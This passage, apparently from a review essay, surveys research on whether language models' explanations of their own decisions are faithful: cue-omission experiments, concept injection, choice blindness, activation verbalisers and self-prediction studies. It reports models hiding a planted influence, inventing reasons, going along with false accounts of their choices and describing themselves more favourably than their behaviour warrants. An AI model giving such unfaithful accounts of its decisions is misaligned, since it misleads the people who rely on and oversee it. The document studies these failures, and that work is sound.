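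When the researchers asked for a change without specifying its size, the models nearly always proposed one that worked, but it was usually much too large. OpenAI's o3 succeeded every time, but overshot by 16 to 50 per cent of the largest possible distance between two cases. When it had to raise a house's value above $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house the data allowed in 46 per cent of cases. When the researchers asked for the smallest change that would work, the models' changes were often too small. On the income task, the average success rate fell from 97 to 36 per cent.

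Random variation does not explain these failures. When the researchers ran Llama 3.3 70B on the income task with 50 rewordings of the prompt, 91.4 per cent of its failed proposals failed every time. Difficulty calculating distances between cases is also an unlikely cause, because the reasoning models did this almost perfectly. A likelier cause appeared in 30 samples of reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1, in which the model wrote about the decision as if another system had made it and never tried to predict its own answer in the changed case. However, telling it to do so raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 per cent.

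Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, reached a more favourable conclusion about large models. They asked each of ten models to edit film reviews and short passages just enough to reverse its own classification. On film reviews, the success rate rose from 4 per cent for the smallest Llama model to 89 per cent for the largest, averaged over three ways of asking. Across both tasks, the success rate rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size.

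Mayne, Kearns and colleagues had found no clear link between a model's general ability and its success, but their tasks, such as naming the smallest house that a model would price above $1.5 million, required knowledge of the model's own threshold. A model can reverse the verdict on a review without that knowledge, by replacing "dull" with "engaging", which any competent reader would expect to work. The effect of size may therefore reflect skill at editing more than self-knowledge.

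Kalyvas and colleagues also had the models list the words behind their classification before editing the text. The edits then stayed closer to the original and overlapped more with words people had marked as important. However, they did not reverse the classification more reliably, so the extra step made the explanations look better but no more faithful.

### Whether explanations help people predict the model

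Mayne, Kang and colleagues make the strongest case in favour of models' explanations. They start from the idea that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. For example, if a hiring assistant says it ignores gender, an observer would expect the same recommendation if the candidate's gender were changed in the file.

In their experiment, a model answers a question and explains its answer. A second model, the predictor, sees the question and answer and predicts what the first model will answer in a slightly different case. It makes one prediction without the explanation and another with it. If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the shares of correct predictions, then:

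$$\text{gain} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}$$

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70 to 79 per cent, they remove 9 of the 30 percentage points of error, a gain of 30 per cent. A gain of zero means the explanations did not help, and a negative gain means they made the predictions less accurate.

The researchers tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics, with five predictors. Every model's explanations helped predict its answer to the second case. The gains ranged from 11.0 to 36.5 per cent, or 3.8 to 10.8 more correct predictions per hundred. The model answered the second case without seeing its earlier explanation, so it could not have been following a reason it had just made up.

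This is good evidence that explanations contain accurate information about how models decide, but weaker evidence that the information comes from the decision itself. When the researchers replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, most of the gain remained. For the GPT-5 family, the gain fell only from 35.9 to 31.7 per cent. Much of it could therefore come from a sensible guess about why anyone would give that answer, like those made by Nisbett and Wilson's outsiders.

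The gains are also averages, and they ranged from 42.8 per cent on questions about diabetes to 6.0 per cent on moral dilemmas. Between about 6 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. The models' inconsistent answers account for only part of this. For Google's gemma-3-27B, a predictor that always chose the model's most likely answer would have achieved a gain of 91 per cent, compared with 34.9 per cent from the explanations.

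In one dilemma, a car would kill four men if it continued straight and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, and its stated reason was that one should not take active measures when the numbers are equal. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve, even though its original explanation had not mentioned gender.

The company could make the same kind of swap by changing the note to say that the manager met Clara and liked her. If the assistant recommended Ben because of his experience, as it says, it should still recommend him.

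## Testing whether a later explanation draws on the decision itself

A language model can reach an answer by one method and then describe another. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it reported carrying the one. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), the network instead followed several paths at once. One path estimated the total, another worked out the last digit exactly, and together they gave 95.

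To trace a computation like this, researchers look for features, which are patterns in the activations that correspond to recognisable ideas, and work out which features influence which. The resulting map is a hypothesis until changing a feature changes the output as predicted. When the model was asked to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, features for Texas became active before it answered "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", which showed that the Texas features had helped produce the original answer.

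Anthropic acknowledges that tracing captures only a fraction of the computation, even on short prompts, and takes a few hours of human work for a prompt of a few dozen words. Two full CVs and a job description would be much harder to trace. The tools can also introduce errors. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that the features belong to a substitute network trained to imitate the original. The Dallas test partly avoids this problem, because "Sacramento" came from the original model.

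Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do the sums "in its head" without such examples. If so, the two skills developed separately, and the same could be true of choosing between job applicants and explaining the choice.

The model was wrong about carrying the one when it described how it added, but it could still have been right that it was adding because the user had asked for a sum. The tracing also covered only the computation that produced the answer. The model's explanation might have used some trace of that computation and misdescribed it, or it might have used none. To find out which, researchers also have to examine the computation that produced the explanation.

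### A known cause that the explanations left out

Eftekharizadeh did this by planting a cause. Small models answered 2,116 multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong answer. The sentence raised the rate at which they chose that answer by 68.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 65.0 for Qwen3-8B, 63.8 for Llama-3.2-3B and 29.7 for Llama-3.2-1B.

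Each model then had to complete the line "Why did you choose (X)? Because", where X was the expert's answer. Three of the four models credited the expert in at most 1.8 per cent of their explanations. Qwen3-8B did so in 6.4 per cent, but much more often when it had not followed the cue (16.7 per cent) than when it had (3.1 per cent). The explanations were limited to 48 tokens, but a wider search of all 8,464 found only eight mentions that the original count had missed.

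The omissions fit two accounts of what happened inside the models. The cue may have played no part in the computation that produced the explanation, or it may have shaped that computation without appearing in the text, for instance by making some arguments for the answer easier to produce than others. Reading more explanations would not help decide between these accounts, so Eftekharizadeh looked at the activations.

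### Three kinds of internal evidence

Researchers commonly offer three kinds of evidence that a model uses some piece of information. They find the parts of the network that an effect depends on (attribution), they copy activations from one run into another and see a change (transport), or they read the information off the activations (recoverability). Eftekharizadeh argues that each can look convincing when the model makes no use of the information. The remedy is to repeat the intervention in a form that no longer carries the information, and count only the difference:

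$$\text{specific effect} = \Delta(\text{intervention carrying the cue}) - \Delta(\text{matched control})$$

Here $\Delta$ is how far an intervention shifts what the model is about to write in its explanation.

To find which parts of the network carry the cue's effect, a researcher disables or replaces parts and checks whether a few of them account for most of it. Some parts matter for writing any fluent sentence, so the researcher compares the results with those for a random set of parts of the same kinds from the same layers. In earlier work with a different cue, 24 of 476 parts accounted for 91 per cent of the cue's effect on the answer, 2.85 times as much as the random set. When Eftekharizadeh tested the explanation, the ratio in the decisive check was 1.85, below the 2.0 that the study required. The effect was also small compared with the random variation in the measurements.

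In the transport experiment, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation, which shifted the explanation by 0.194. This resembles the experiment by Afendulev and colleagues, who replaced a model's stored states and found that its report of its source changed. But activations copied from another run can disturb a model whatever they represent, so Eftekharizadeh also copied activations from a run in which the expert had named a different wrong answer. If the explanation depended on which answer the expert had named, these activations should have had a different effect, but they shifted the explanation by nearly the same amount, 0.189. In a version that controlled for text length, the difference between the two effects was −0.0017, with an interval from −0.041 to 0.022.

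Recoverability gave the most impressive numbers. A direction in the activations identified which answer the expert had named, and accounted for 94 to 97 per cent of the relevant variation on new questions in the three main models. But a model can represent something without using it. Someone might be able to read the typeface of Ben's CV from the recruiting assistant's activations even if the typeface had no influence on the choice. Eftekharizadeh therefore erased the direction and looked for a change in the explanation:

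$$\mathbf{h} \leftarrow \mathbf{h} - \langle \mathbf{h}, \mathbf{v} \rangle\,\mathbf{v}$$

In this formula, $\mathbf{h}$ is the vector of activations at the last token before the answer, and $\mathbf{v}$ is the direction, scaled to length one. The formula removes the part of $\mathbf{h}$ that lies along $\mathbf{v}$.

The largest effect was 0.0028, in Llama-3.2-3B, on a scale where 1 is the effect of having the expert name a different answer. This was reliably larger than the effect of erasing a random direction with similar statistical properties, which many researchers would have accepted as evidence of use. Eftekharizadeh added a stricter control, fitting a new direction in the same way after scrambling the labels for which answer the expert had named. Erasing this meaningless direction produced 61 to 76 per cent of the same effect, so the result failed the study's rule, which required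 convincing evidence that the share was below half. Qwen3-1.7B showed no detectable effect. In Qwen3-8B, replacing the cue's component with the one for a different answer had a detectable effect, but it was only about 0.01 per cent as large as the effect of changing the cue itself.

Llama-3.2-1B did pass when Eftekharizadeh replaced the component in this way. But the edits along the true direction were roughly three times as large as those along the scrambled direction and twelve times as large as those along the random one, so the bigger effect may simply reflect the size of the edits.

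### Why access is "not established" and not disproved

Eftekharizadeh concludes that causal access, meaning that the cue's identity influences the computation behind the explanation, is "not established" in the three main models. A failed control removes a reason to believe in access, but the information could have taken a route that these tests missed. It could be spread over several positions, or stored in a form that no single direction captures. Eftekharizadeh also chose the layer where the cue was easiest to read, which was near the start of the network, close to the words of the cue, and the model may use the information elsewhere.

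The design adds two difficulties. When the expert names a different answer, the expert also stops agreeing with the answer the model has to explain, so either change could cause an effect. Every model also had to explain the expert's answer even when it had not followed the cue and had chosen another answer, so in those cases it was explaining a decision it had never made.

A model could also simply reread the expert's sentence, which was still in the conversation, while explaining its decision. An edit at one later position would not prevent this. An explanation that relied on the sentence would draw on the transcript, and not necessarily on anything left over from the decision.

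These results are compatible with those of Afendulev and colleagues, because a model may use a trace of its decision when answering a narrow question but not when writing an open-ended explanation. To apply the transport test, the recruiting company could copy activations into the run that answers "Why Ben?", first from a run in which the manager's note praised Ben and then from one in which it praised Clara. Only the difference between the two effects would be evidence that the explanation draws on the decision.

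### Naming an implanted concept

Eftekharizadeh looked for a trace of something the model had read. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, instead put a known state into a model and asked whether the model could report it. Lindsey counts a report as introspective only if it meets four conditions:

- It is accurate.
- It would have been different if the state had been different.
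- It does not depend on the model's reading its own output.
- The model has registered the state as a state of its own before describing it, and is not merely blurting out a word.

Lindsey's experiments provide only indirect evidence for the last condition.

To represent a concept such as "dust", Lindsey recorded a model's activations when someone asked it to talk about dust, then subtracted its average activations for other words. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that researchers might inject a thought, added this difference to its activations, and asked whether it noticed one. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20 per cent of trials. It never claimed to notice a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

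When Opus 4.1 reported an injection, it did so before it had written anything that could have revealed the concept. The same injections did not increase its "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to say yes does not explain these reports. But in most trials the model failed to report the injection correctly. After an injection of "ocean", for example, it denied having an injected thought and added that the ocean remained calm. Even its successful replies contained details, such as how the thought felt, that Lindsey could not verify and suspects the model may have made up.

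Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open models and found that the models could detect an injection but not reliably identify it. The models' wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete words such as "apple". An assistant with only this ability might detect that something unusual had affected its recommendation but misidentify the cause.

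A model's denial can be just as misleading. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier part of a conversation with a Qwen model of 32 billion weights. By default the model denied any injection, although its activations showed clear signs that it had detected one. These signs faded in the last layers. When the researchers gave the model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, its detection rate rose from 0.3 to 39.9 per cent, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 per cent. It also became better at identifying which of nine concepts they had injected, but its answers carried only 1.05 bits of information about the concept, compared with the roughly 3.17 bits needed to identify one of nine equally likely concepts without error.

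Training may explain some of these denials. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) notes that introspection and the tendency to refuse requests are in tension in many current models, and Lindsey found that some older models did better in versions trained to avoid refusals. So if the recruiting assistant says it cannot know why it chose Ben, that may be a learned reply rather than an accurate report of what it can detect.

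### Whether the model meant what it said

Another of Lindsey's experiments is closer to Anscombe's question. The experimenter shows a model a sentence and asks for the first word that comes to mind. Before the model can reply, the experimenter fills in a random word, such as "bread", as though the model had said it, then asks whether the model meant to say it or whether it was an accident. The model usually answers, correctly, that it was an accident.

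Lindsey then injected the concept of bread into the activations for the sentence that came before the reply, and Claude Opus 4.1 disowned the word significantly less often. This reduction was larger than with any unrelated concept. It did not occur when Lindsey injected the matching concept after the reply, while the model was reading the question about it. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect, and many other models showed a weaker one.

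This bears on the knowledge condition, because someone who says "I didn't mean to" is denying that Anscombe's question "Why?" applies. If the model had judged its reply only by rereading the conversation, it should have given the same answer with and without the injection, since the words were identical. Its answer changed, so the answer depended on a state from before the reply, as a genuine report of an intention would.

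The experiment is evidence about what the model draws on when someone asks about its intentions. It does not establish that the model knows those intentions, since the injection led it to claim a word it had never chosen. Nor is it quite clear what the model draws on, because, as Lindsey notes, a model could look up a stored plan or work out afresh what it would have said. The injection might have made "bread" seem a natural response to the sentence without creating anything like a plan to say it.

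When the model accepted "bread", its claim to have meant the word depended on an earlier state, but it made up the explanation of why the word had come to mind. An assistant could therefore be right that it meant to recommend Ben and still make up the reason, which is what Clara wants to know.

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) ran a related test without artificial concepts. They asked Llama-3.1-70B to think of a food and explain why it was interesting. The model usually chose a topic before writing its first word. When the researchers started its answer with "Haggis is", it often correctly identified the opening as not its own, even though haggis is a good answer.

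The researchers then replaced the stored keys and values for the user's message with those from a message that had asked for a description of haggis. The model stopped reporting that someone else had written its opening. Across five topics, the probability that it would report this had been between 0.56 and 0.99. It fell to 0.16 for one topic and below 0.01 for the other four. When the model had written its whole answer freely, the opposite swap led it to deny writing the opening for all eight topics tested, though not at every moment the researchers tried the swap.

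The swap worked even when the researchers made it after the answer was complete, just before the model gave its verdict. The model apparently compares its answer with the stored states only when it needs to. It could still meet Anscombe's standard, provided that the intention already existed.

However, after the swap, the model may only have judged whether its answer fitted what the user seemed to have asked for. The transplanted states came from a message that asked for haggis, so they contained information about both the request and any plan the model had formed. A better test would transplant states from two runs with the same request in which the model had chosen different foods.

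### Choice blindness in models

A model that correctly rejects a false account of its choice may be relying only on the text of the conversation, not on the decision itself. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, adapted choice-blindness experiments to fifteen language models that judged which of two AI responses was better. If a model picked response B, for example, Wu replied as though it had picked A and asked what made A stronger. Human judges in a similar experiment missed 91 per cent of the swaps.

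Nine models accepted the false choice in at most 1.5 per cent of trials when their original choice and reasoning were still in the conversation. The other six accepted it in between 4.1 and 33.0 per cent. In one pilot case, DeepSeek-V3 had rejected A as unhelpful and repetitive. When Wu told the model it had preferred A, it praised A for answering the user's request directly and criticised B as confusing.

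Wu then had the models give only a letter in the first round, without reasoning. Four of the fifteen became significantly more likely to accept a false choice, and DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent. Six models still caught nearly every swap, and one became less likely to accept a false choice. Wu concludes that at least some models detect swaps through shallow text matching rather than self-monitoring.

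That conclusion fits the four models that got worse, but even they did not need to remember anything, because the letter they had chosen was still in the conversation. A model that accepted the wrong letter was overlooking its own words or going along with the user. Going along is plausible, because when Wu described the choice correctly but openly pressed the models to change it, the thirteen models gave in at a median rate of 91.4 per cent. The models that caught every swap may have done so by checking the letter. Neither result shows whether a model can use anything from the decision beyond the text.

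Wu also found that models accepted a false choice more readily when their original preference was weak. The recruiting company should therefore be especially careful with close decisions such as the one between Ben and Clara.

### Turning activations into text

Researchers can also use other models to put a model's internal states into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two additional language models: a verbaliser, which writes a short description of an activation from the model under study, and a reconstructor, which tries to recreate the activation from that description alone. They train the two together, rewarding the verbaliser when the reconstruction is close to the original activation.

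If $h$ is the original activation, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation, the usual score is:

$$\text{share recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{average of } \lVert h - \hat h \rVert^2}{\text{average of } \lVert h - \bar h \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means the reconstructor did no better than always giving the average. Šekrst and Geld report scores between about 0.6 and 0.8 for three Claude models.

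Šekrst and Geld object that a good reconstruction shows only that a description identifies an activation, not that it correctly explains what the activation does. Their hypothetical example describes an activation as responding to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first half might be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, deleting the second half, or replacing it with a false claim about the activation's purpose, would not lower the score much. The score does not test the claim about what the model is deciding, which is the part people most want to know.

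One of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own experiments supports this objection. They removed individual claims from descriptions and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Removing true claims did more damage than removing false ones, but removing false claims related to the text did more damage than removing unrelated false ones. A false claim can therefore improve the reconstruction if it is close to the subject. All the removed claims were about the text the model had read, not its reasoning. The rate of invented details also stayed flat during training.

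The method can still produce useful leads. In one case, researchers rigged a tool's result, and the model ignored it and repeated its earlier answer. The descriptions indicated that the model was relying on a stored answer, and separately tracing the computation confirmed this. In another case, the descriptions suggested that a model was planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit". The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse" in the description and used the reconstructor to turn the difference between the two versions into a change in the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

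Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise treating the descriptions as hypotheses to check by other means. Šekrst and Geld reply that independent checks are hardest to find where people most need them, for example when a model may be hiding a goal. This problem is serious for claims about what a model believes or wants, but less so in the recruiting case, where the company knows what was in the file and can change it.

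Suppose a verbaliser reads an activation from just before the assistant wrote "Ben" and produces the description "the manager's favourite, a safe choice". The activation may only record that the note was in the file. The company could change "Ben" to "Clara" in the description, use the reconstructor to alter the activation to match, and see whether the recommendation changes. If it did, the altered state would have a causal role in the choice, but the company would still have to rule out that the edit had simply made the assistant more likely to write the name "Clara".

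## Testing for self-knowledge that an observer lacks, and training for it

The recruiting assistant could correctly explain why it chose Ben without drawing on anything inside itself, because an outsider like those in Nisbett and Wilson's study might guess the same reason. A correct report therefore does not prove privileged access, which is access to information about one's own states that an equally well-informed observer could not get from behaviour alone.

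To test for it, researchers give a second model, B, the same records as the model under study, A, and compare how accurately each describes A:

$$\text{self-advantage} = \text{accuracy of A about A} - \text{accuracy of B about A}$$

A positive result is evidence of privileged access only if B is a fair observer. B might also do worse because it is less capable than A, has seen fewer records or works differently.

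### Models predicting themselves and each other

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used this test to find out whether language models can predict their own behaviour better than other models can. They asked a model about the response it would give to a prompt, such as what the second character would be, without letting it respond. They then ran the model on the prompt in a separate conversation to check its prediction. Before the test, they trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. Both then had to predict the first model's behaviour on new kinds of task.

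Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly in 48.5 per cent of cases, while GPT-4o, a more capable model, predicted Llama's behaviour correctly in 31.8 per cent. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent when predicting itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent when predicting GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so a difference in ability cannot explain the result. A shortage of examples cannot explain it either, because GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

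The researchers then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without including any questions about GPT-4o itself. Where its behaviour had changed, GPT-4o's predictions about itself matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent, so the predictions did not come only from a memorised description.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves, by working out the answer internally and then reading off its second character. That would explain why they failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the protagonist's name in a story they would write. It would also mean that they had access to what they would answer, but not necessarily to the reasons for it.

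The advantage disappeared on a question much closer to Clara's, which was whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would make Llama change its answer. Llama was right 74.5 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 76.5 per cent.

### Using a near-twin as the observer

Llama and GPT-4o may predict each other badly just because they differ in many ways. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) dealt with this in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* by including observers almost identical to the model under study, such as models that differed only in the random numbers their training started from.

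They measured a model's preference between two sentences directly, from the probabilities it gave them:

$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

Researchers asked 21 open models which sentence in each of 294 pairs was better English, or whether each sentence was acceptable. They compared each model's answers with the probabilities that it and the other models assigned to the sentences. If a model has privileged access to its own grammatical preferences, its answers should match its own probabilities better than those of a very similar model. The match was closer for more similar models, but being the same model made no detectable difference beyond that.

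These models had no training in describing themselves, so their results are compatible with those of Binder and colleagues, who also found that models predicted themselves poorly before training. But Binder and colleagues never used a near-twin as the observer, so part of the advantage they found may come from a model's similarity to itself. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports evidence for both self-knowledge and similarity. Trained models explained their own internal workings better than other trained models did, even when the others were more capable, and a model's explanations were more accurate the more it resembled the model it was explaining.

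The same doubt applies to a finding by Mayne, Kang and colleagues. A predictor model predicted another model's answers slightly better when given that model's own explanations than when given those of unrelated models. This advantage appeared in every model family they tested. Some of it could come from the model's own reasoning text, which the unrelated models could not see, but the advantage also appeared for Google's Gemma 3 models, which write no such reasoning. However, explanations from a nearly identical model might have been just as useful.

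### Guessing one's own temperature

The sampling temperature controls how randomly a program picks each token. At temperature $T$, it picks a token $w$ with probability proportional to $P(w)^{1/T}$, so a higher temperature gives unlikely tokens a better chance.

Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, count a report as introspective if it accurately describes an internal state that helped to cause the report. A Gemini model failed this test when it wrote a poem about elephants and then claimed to have read it aloud several times. Another Gemini model passed when asked to write a sentence about elephants and guess its own temperature, because the temperature influenced the sentence, which in turn influenced the guess. At a low setting, it wrote that elephants are the largest land animals and answered "low". At a high setting,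 it wrote about "relentless hordes" stampeding across flood plains and answered "high".

Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too broad. Suppose someone takes a sleeping woman's temperature and shows her the thermometer when she wakes. She can then say correctly whether she has a fever, but not by introspection. On their definition, introspection must be more reliable than any method available to an outsider using the same amount of computation or less.

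One study asked four models to write "factual" or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a low temperature after a factual sentence and a high one after a crazy sentence, whatever the actual setting. Other models judging the same sentences did no worse, and no model beat chance.

This is a good objection to the example, but the experiment provides little evidence about other internal states. The program applies the temperature after the model has computed its probabilities, so the temperature affects the model only through the words the program picks. By contrast, whatever led the assistant to choose Ben was at some point in its activations. If the assistant reread its recommendation and inferred its own reason, it could meet Comșa and Shanahan's criterion, but the manager could infer the reason from the same text.

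### When the input gives the answer away

In some experiments, models appear to report their own activations. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) checked whether the input alone would have been enough to produce these reports.

In one earlier experiment, a model saw sentences with labels that researchers had computed from its activations, and then predicted the labels of new sentences. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel trained a simple classifier on only the numbers that represent the words before the model processes them, and it matched or beat the model. They also tested the model with arbitrary labels that could not be predicted from a sentence's meaning. Its accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

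Another experiment tested whether models could tell how strongly their own knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, competed with a text that named Rome instead. When choosing among three labels for the strength of its own knowledge, Llama-3-70B was right 46 per cent of the time. A classifier that saw only the words "France" and "Rome" was right 50 per cent of the time.

Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, had models repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, the model received a score computed from its activations by an undisclosed rule. It could not raise the score by changing the text, but it might have learned to raise it if it could use its own activations. Four models showed only small and inconsistent effects. Controlling a state is harder than reporting one, however, so a model that fails this task may still be able to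 report its states.

When a researcher injects a concept into a model's activations, no text reveals it, so detecting the injection requires privileged access. But the model may detect only that something is unusual. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel therefore added trials with no injection, in which they used the prompt to tell the model that it was obsessed with some topic. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B frequently reported an injection in these trials too. Even when they could choose between "the prompt" and "my activations" as the source, they did not reliably distinguish the two.

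Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel also argue that privileged access is not enough for introspection in a strong sense. A model uses its activations to decide whether a film review is positive, but nobody calls that introspection. A program could detect injections without monitoring itself, by printing "my activations were altered" whenever some number crossed a threshold. For introspection in the strong sense, they require the model to have a state that represents another of its states, such as a representation that an answer was a guess. They acknowledge that this requirement comes from one family of theories and that other theories have weaker requirements.

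Clara does not need the assistant to have a state about its own state. If its explanation changed whenever the note's influence changed, and no observer could track that influence as well, she would have good reason to rely on the explanation, whatever mechanism produced it. Anscombe's standard may not require a state about a state either, since on Campbell's reading practical knowledge is the intention itself.

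### Whose behaviour a self-description fits

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) compared 12 models' predictions about their own behaviour with how the models behaved in nine evaluations. These covered behaviour such as giving in to pushback, lying under pressure and breaking a company's rules. One evaluation measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, for each exam subject. Blandfort and Pawar then correlated the predicted and measured rates, where 1 is a perfect match.

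| What the prediction was based on | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model's report about itself, given a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model's report about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| The model's report about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model's report about AI agents in general, given the exact questions | 0.28 |
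| The average of other models' reports about themselves, given the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

The 0.35 makes the other models look slightly better than they are, because averaging several reports removes some of their random error. In a fairer comparison, each model's answers when given the exact questions correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and 0.25 with that of the other models.

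The models differed enough that self-knowledge could have mattered. In the evaluations on company rules, most of the reliable variation was specific to each model. Larger models did not give detectably more accurate reports about themselves. When given a record of a model's past behaviour, a separate model predicted that model better than the model itself did. The one consistent effect of asking a model about itself was a more favourable answer. Given only a description, models estimated their own rates of harmful behaviour to be 15 percentage points lower than those of AI agents in general.

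These results are most relevant to questions such as "Do you tend to favour applicants the manager likes?" A tendency across many files need not be represented in any single run of the model. "Why Ben?" is about one decision, which may have left traces in the cache, so the assistant could be better able to answer it.

### Teaching models to report what they weigh

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave models preferences that nobody could guess and then asked about them. They invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make, such as Macbeth choosing a flat. Every option had five attributes, and each attribute had a random weight $\omega_i$ between −100 and 100. The character chose whichever option had the higher score:

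$$\text{score} = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i o_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character, but never showed them the weights. In new conversations, they asked each model how heavily it weighted each attribute when choosing for a character. The trained GPT-4o's reported weights correlated at 0.54 with the weights its choices implied. For the original GPT-4o, which had not learned the choices, the correlation was only 0.10, so common sense does not explain the result. The trained model also could not have inferred the weights by rereading its choices, because they were in other conversations.

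The researchers then trained the models on the correct weights for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation rose to 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.75 for GPT-4o-mini, which is similar to what Morris, Carlson and colleagues found for people. The training also raised the correlation for new characters whose preferences the researchers had not set, such as Jean Valjean choosing a cereal, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini.

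This last result is impressive but harder to interpret, because these preferences came from the models' ordinary ideas about what people like. An observer might share those ideas, and Plunkett and colleagues did not test whether a second model could report the preferences equally well. They also tested only choices between options with listed attributes. They do not claim that the models introspect, and suggest that learning to choose in a certain way may also have taught the models to describe themselves that way.

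*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports a simple version of that side effect. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its answers to 500 prompts with randomly assigned words. It then became better at answering "What will my first word likely be?", a question that was not in its training.

### Teaching models to report what they used

Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, trained models to state whether a piece of information had changed their answer. Clara wants to know something similar about the note. Suppose a user suggests an answer and the model gives it. The researchers remove the suggestion and ask again four times. If the model gives the same answer at most once, they count the suggestion as influential. If it gives the same answer at least three times, they don't, because the model would probably have given that answer anyway.

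A good report has to credit influential information and leave out the rest, so the researchers averaged the share of each that a model handled correctly:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{influential cases credited} + \text{other cases not credited}\right)$$

Here both terms are proportions, and guessing gives 0.50. Eleven leading models scored between 0.50 and 0.66. Most of them rarely admitted that they had relied on the suggestion. GPT-5 mini said it had relied on the suggestion in 71 per cent of the cases where the suggestion influenced its answer, but also in 65 per cent of the cases where it did not, so these statements were a poor guide to whether the suggestion had influenced it.

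The training method, CREDIT, keeps a model's reasoning and answer and replaces only the last line, which states what the answer relied on. The reruns determine the correct line, so nobody has to label the examples. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86 for Qwen3-8B and reached 0.85 to 0.90 in three other models. Some cases are easy, because a model that gives a wrong answer the user suggested has probably followed the suggestion. In the harder cases, where the answer agreed with the suggestion, Qwen3-8B's accuracy still rose from 0.49 to 0.77.

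Training the same model to admit the influence in its reasoning brought its balanced accuracy there to 0.74, but its balanced accuracy in the final answer stayed at 0.50, so the training did not help the user.

The next table gives Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy for each source of information. The full training covered user suggestions, retrieved passages, results from software tools and answers from another AI, so the sources in the last three rows are new to the model.

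| Source of the information | Before training | Trained on user suggestions only | Trained on four sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's suggestion | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Result from a software tool | 0.72 | 0.53 | 0.84 |
| Another AI's answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Data attached to the question | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| Someone's claimed expertise | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Note in the system prompt | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.63 |

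When the researchers trained the model on only one source, it learned to credit either that source or nothing. Even after the full training, the gains on new sources shrank when the researchers reworded the prompts. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.75 in cases with two conflicting pieces of information, a kind of case the training had not included.

### Making statements and behaviour agree

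Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, propose training models for consistency across many answers instead of judging each answer separately. For two related inputs $x_1$ and $x_2$, with answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, training would raise the average value of a function $\phi$ that scores how well the answers fit together:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\phi(x_1, y_1, x_2, y_2)\right]$$

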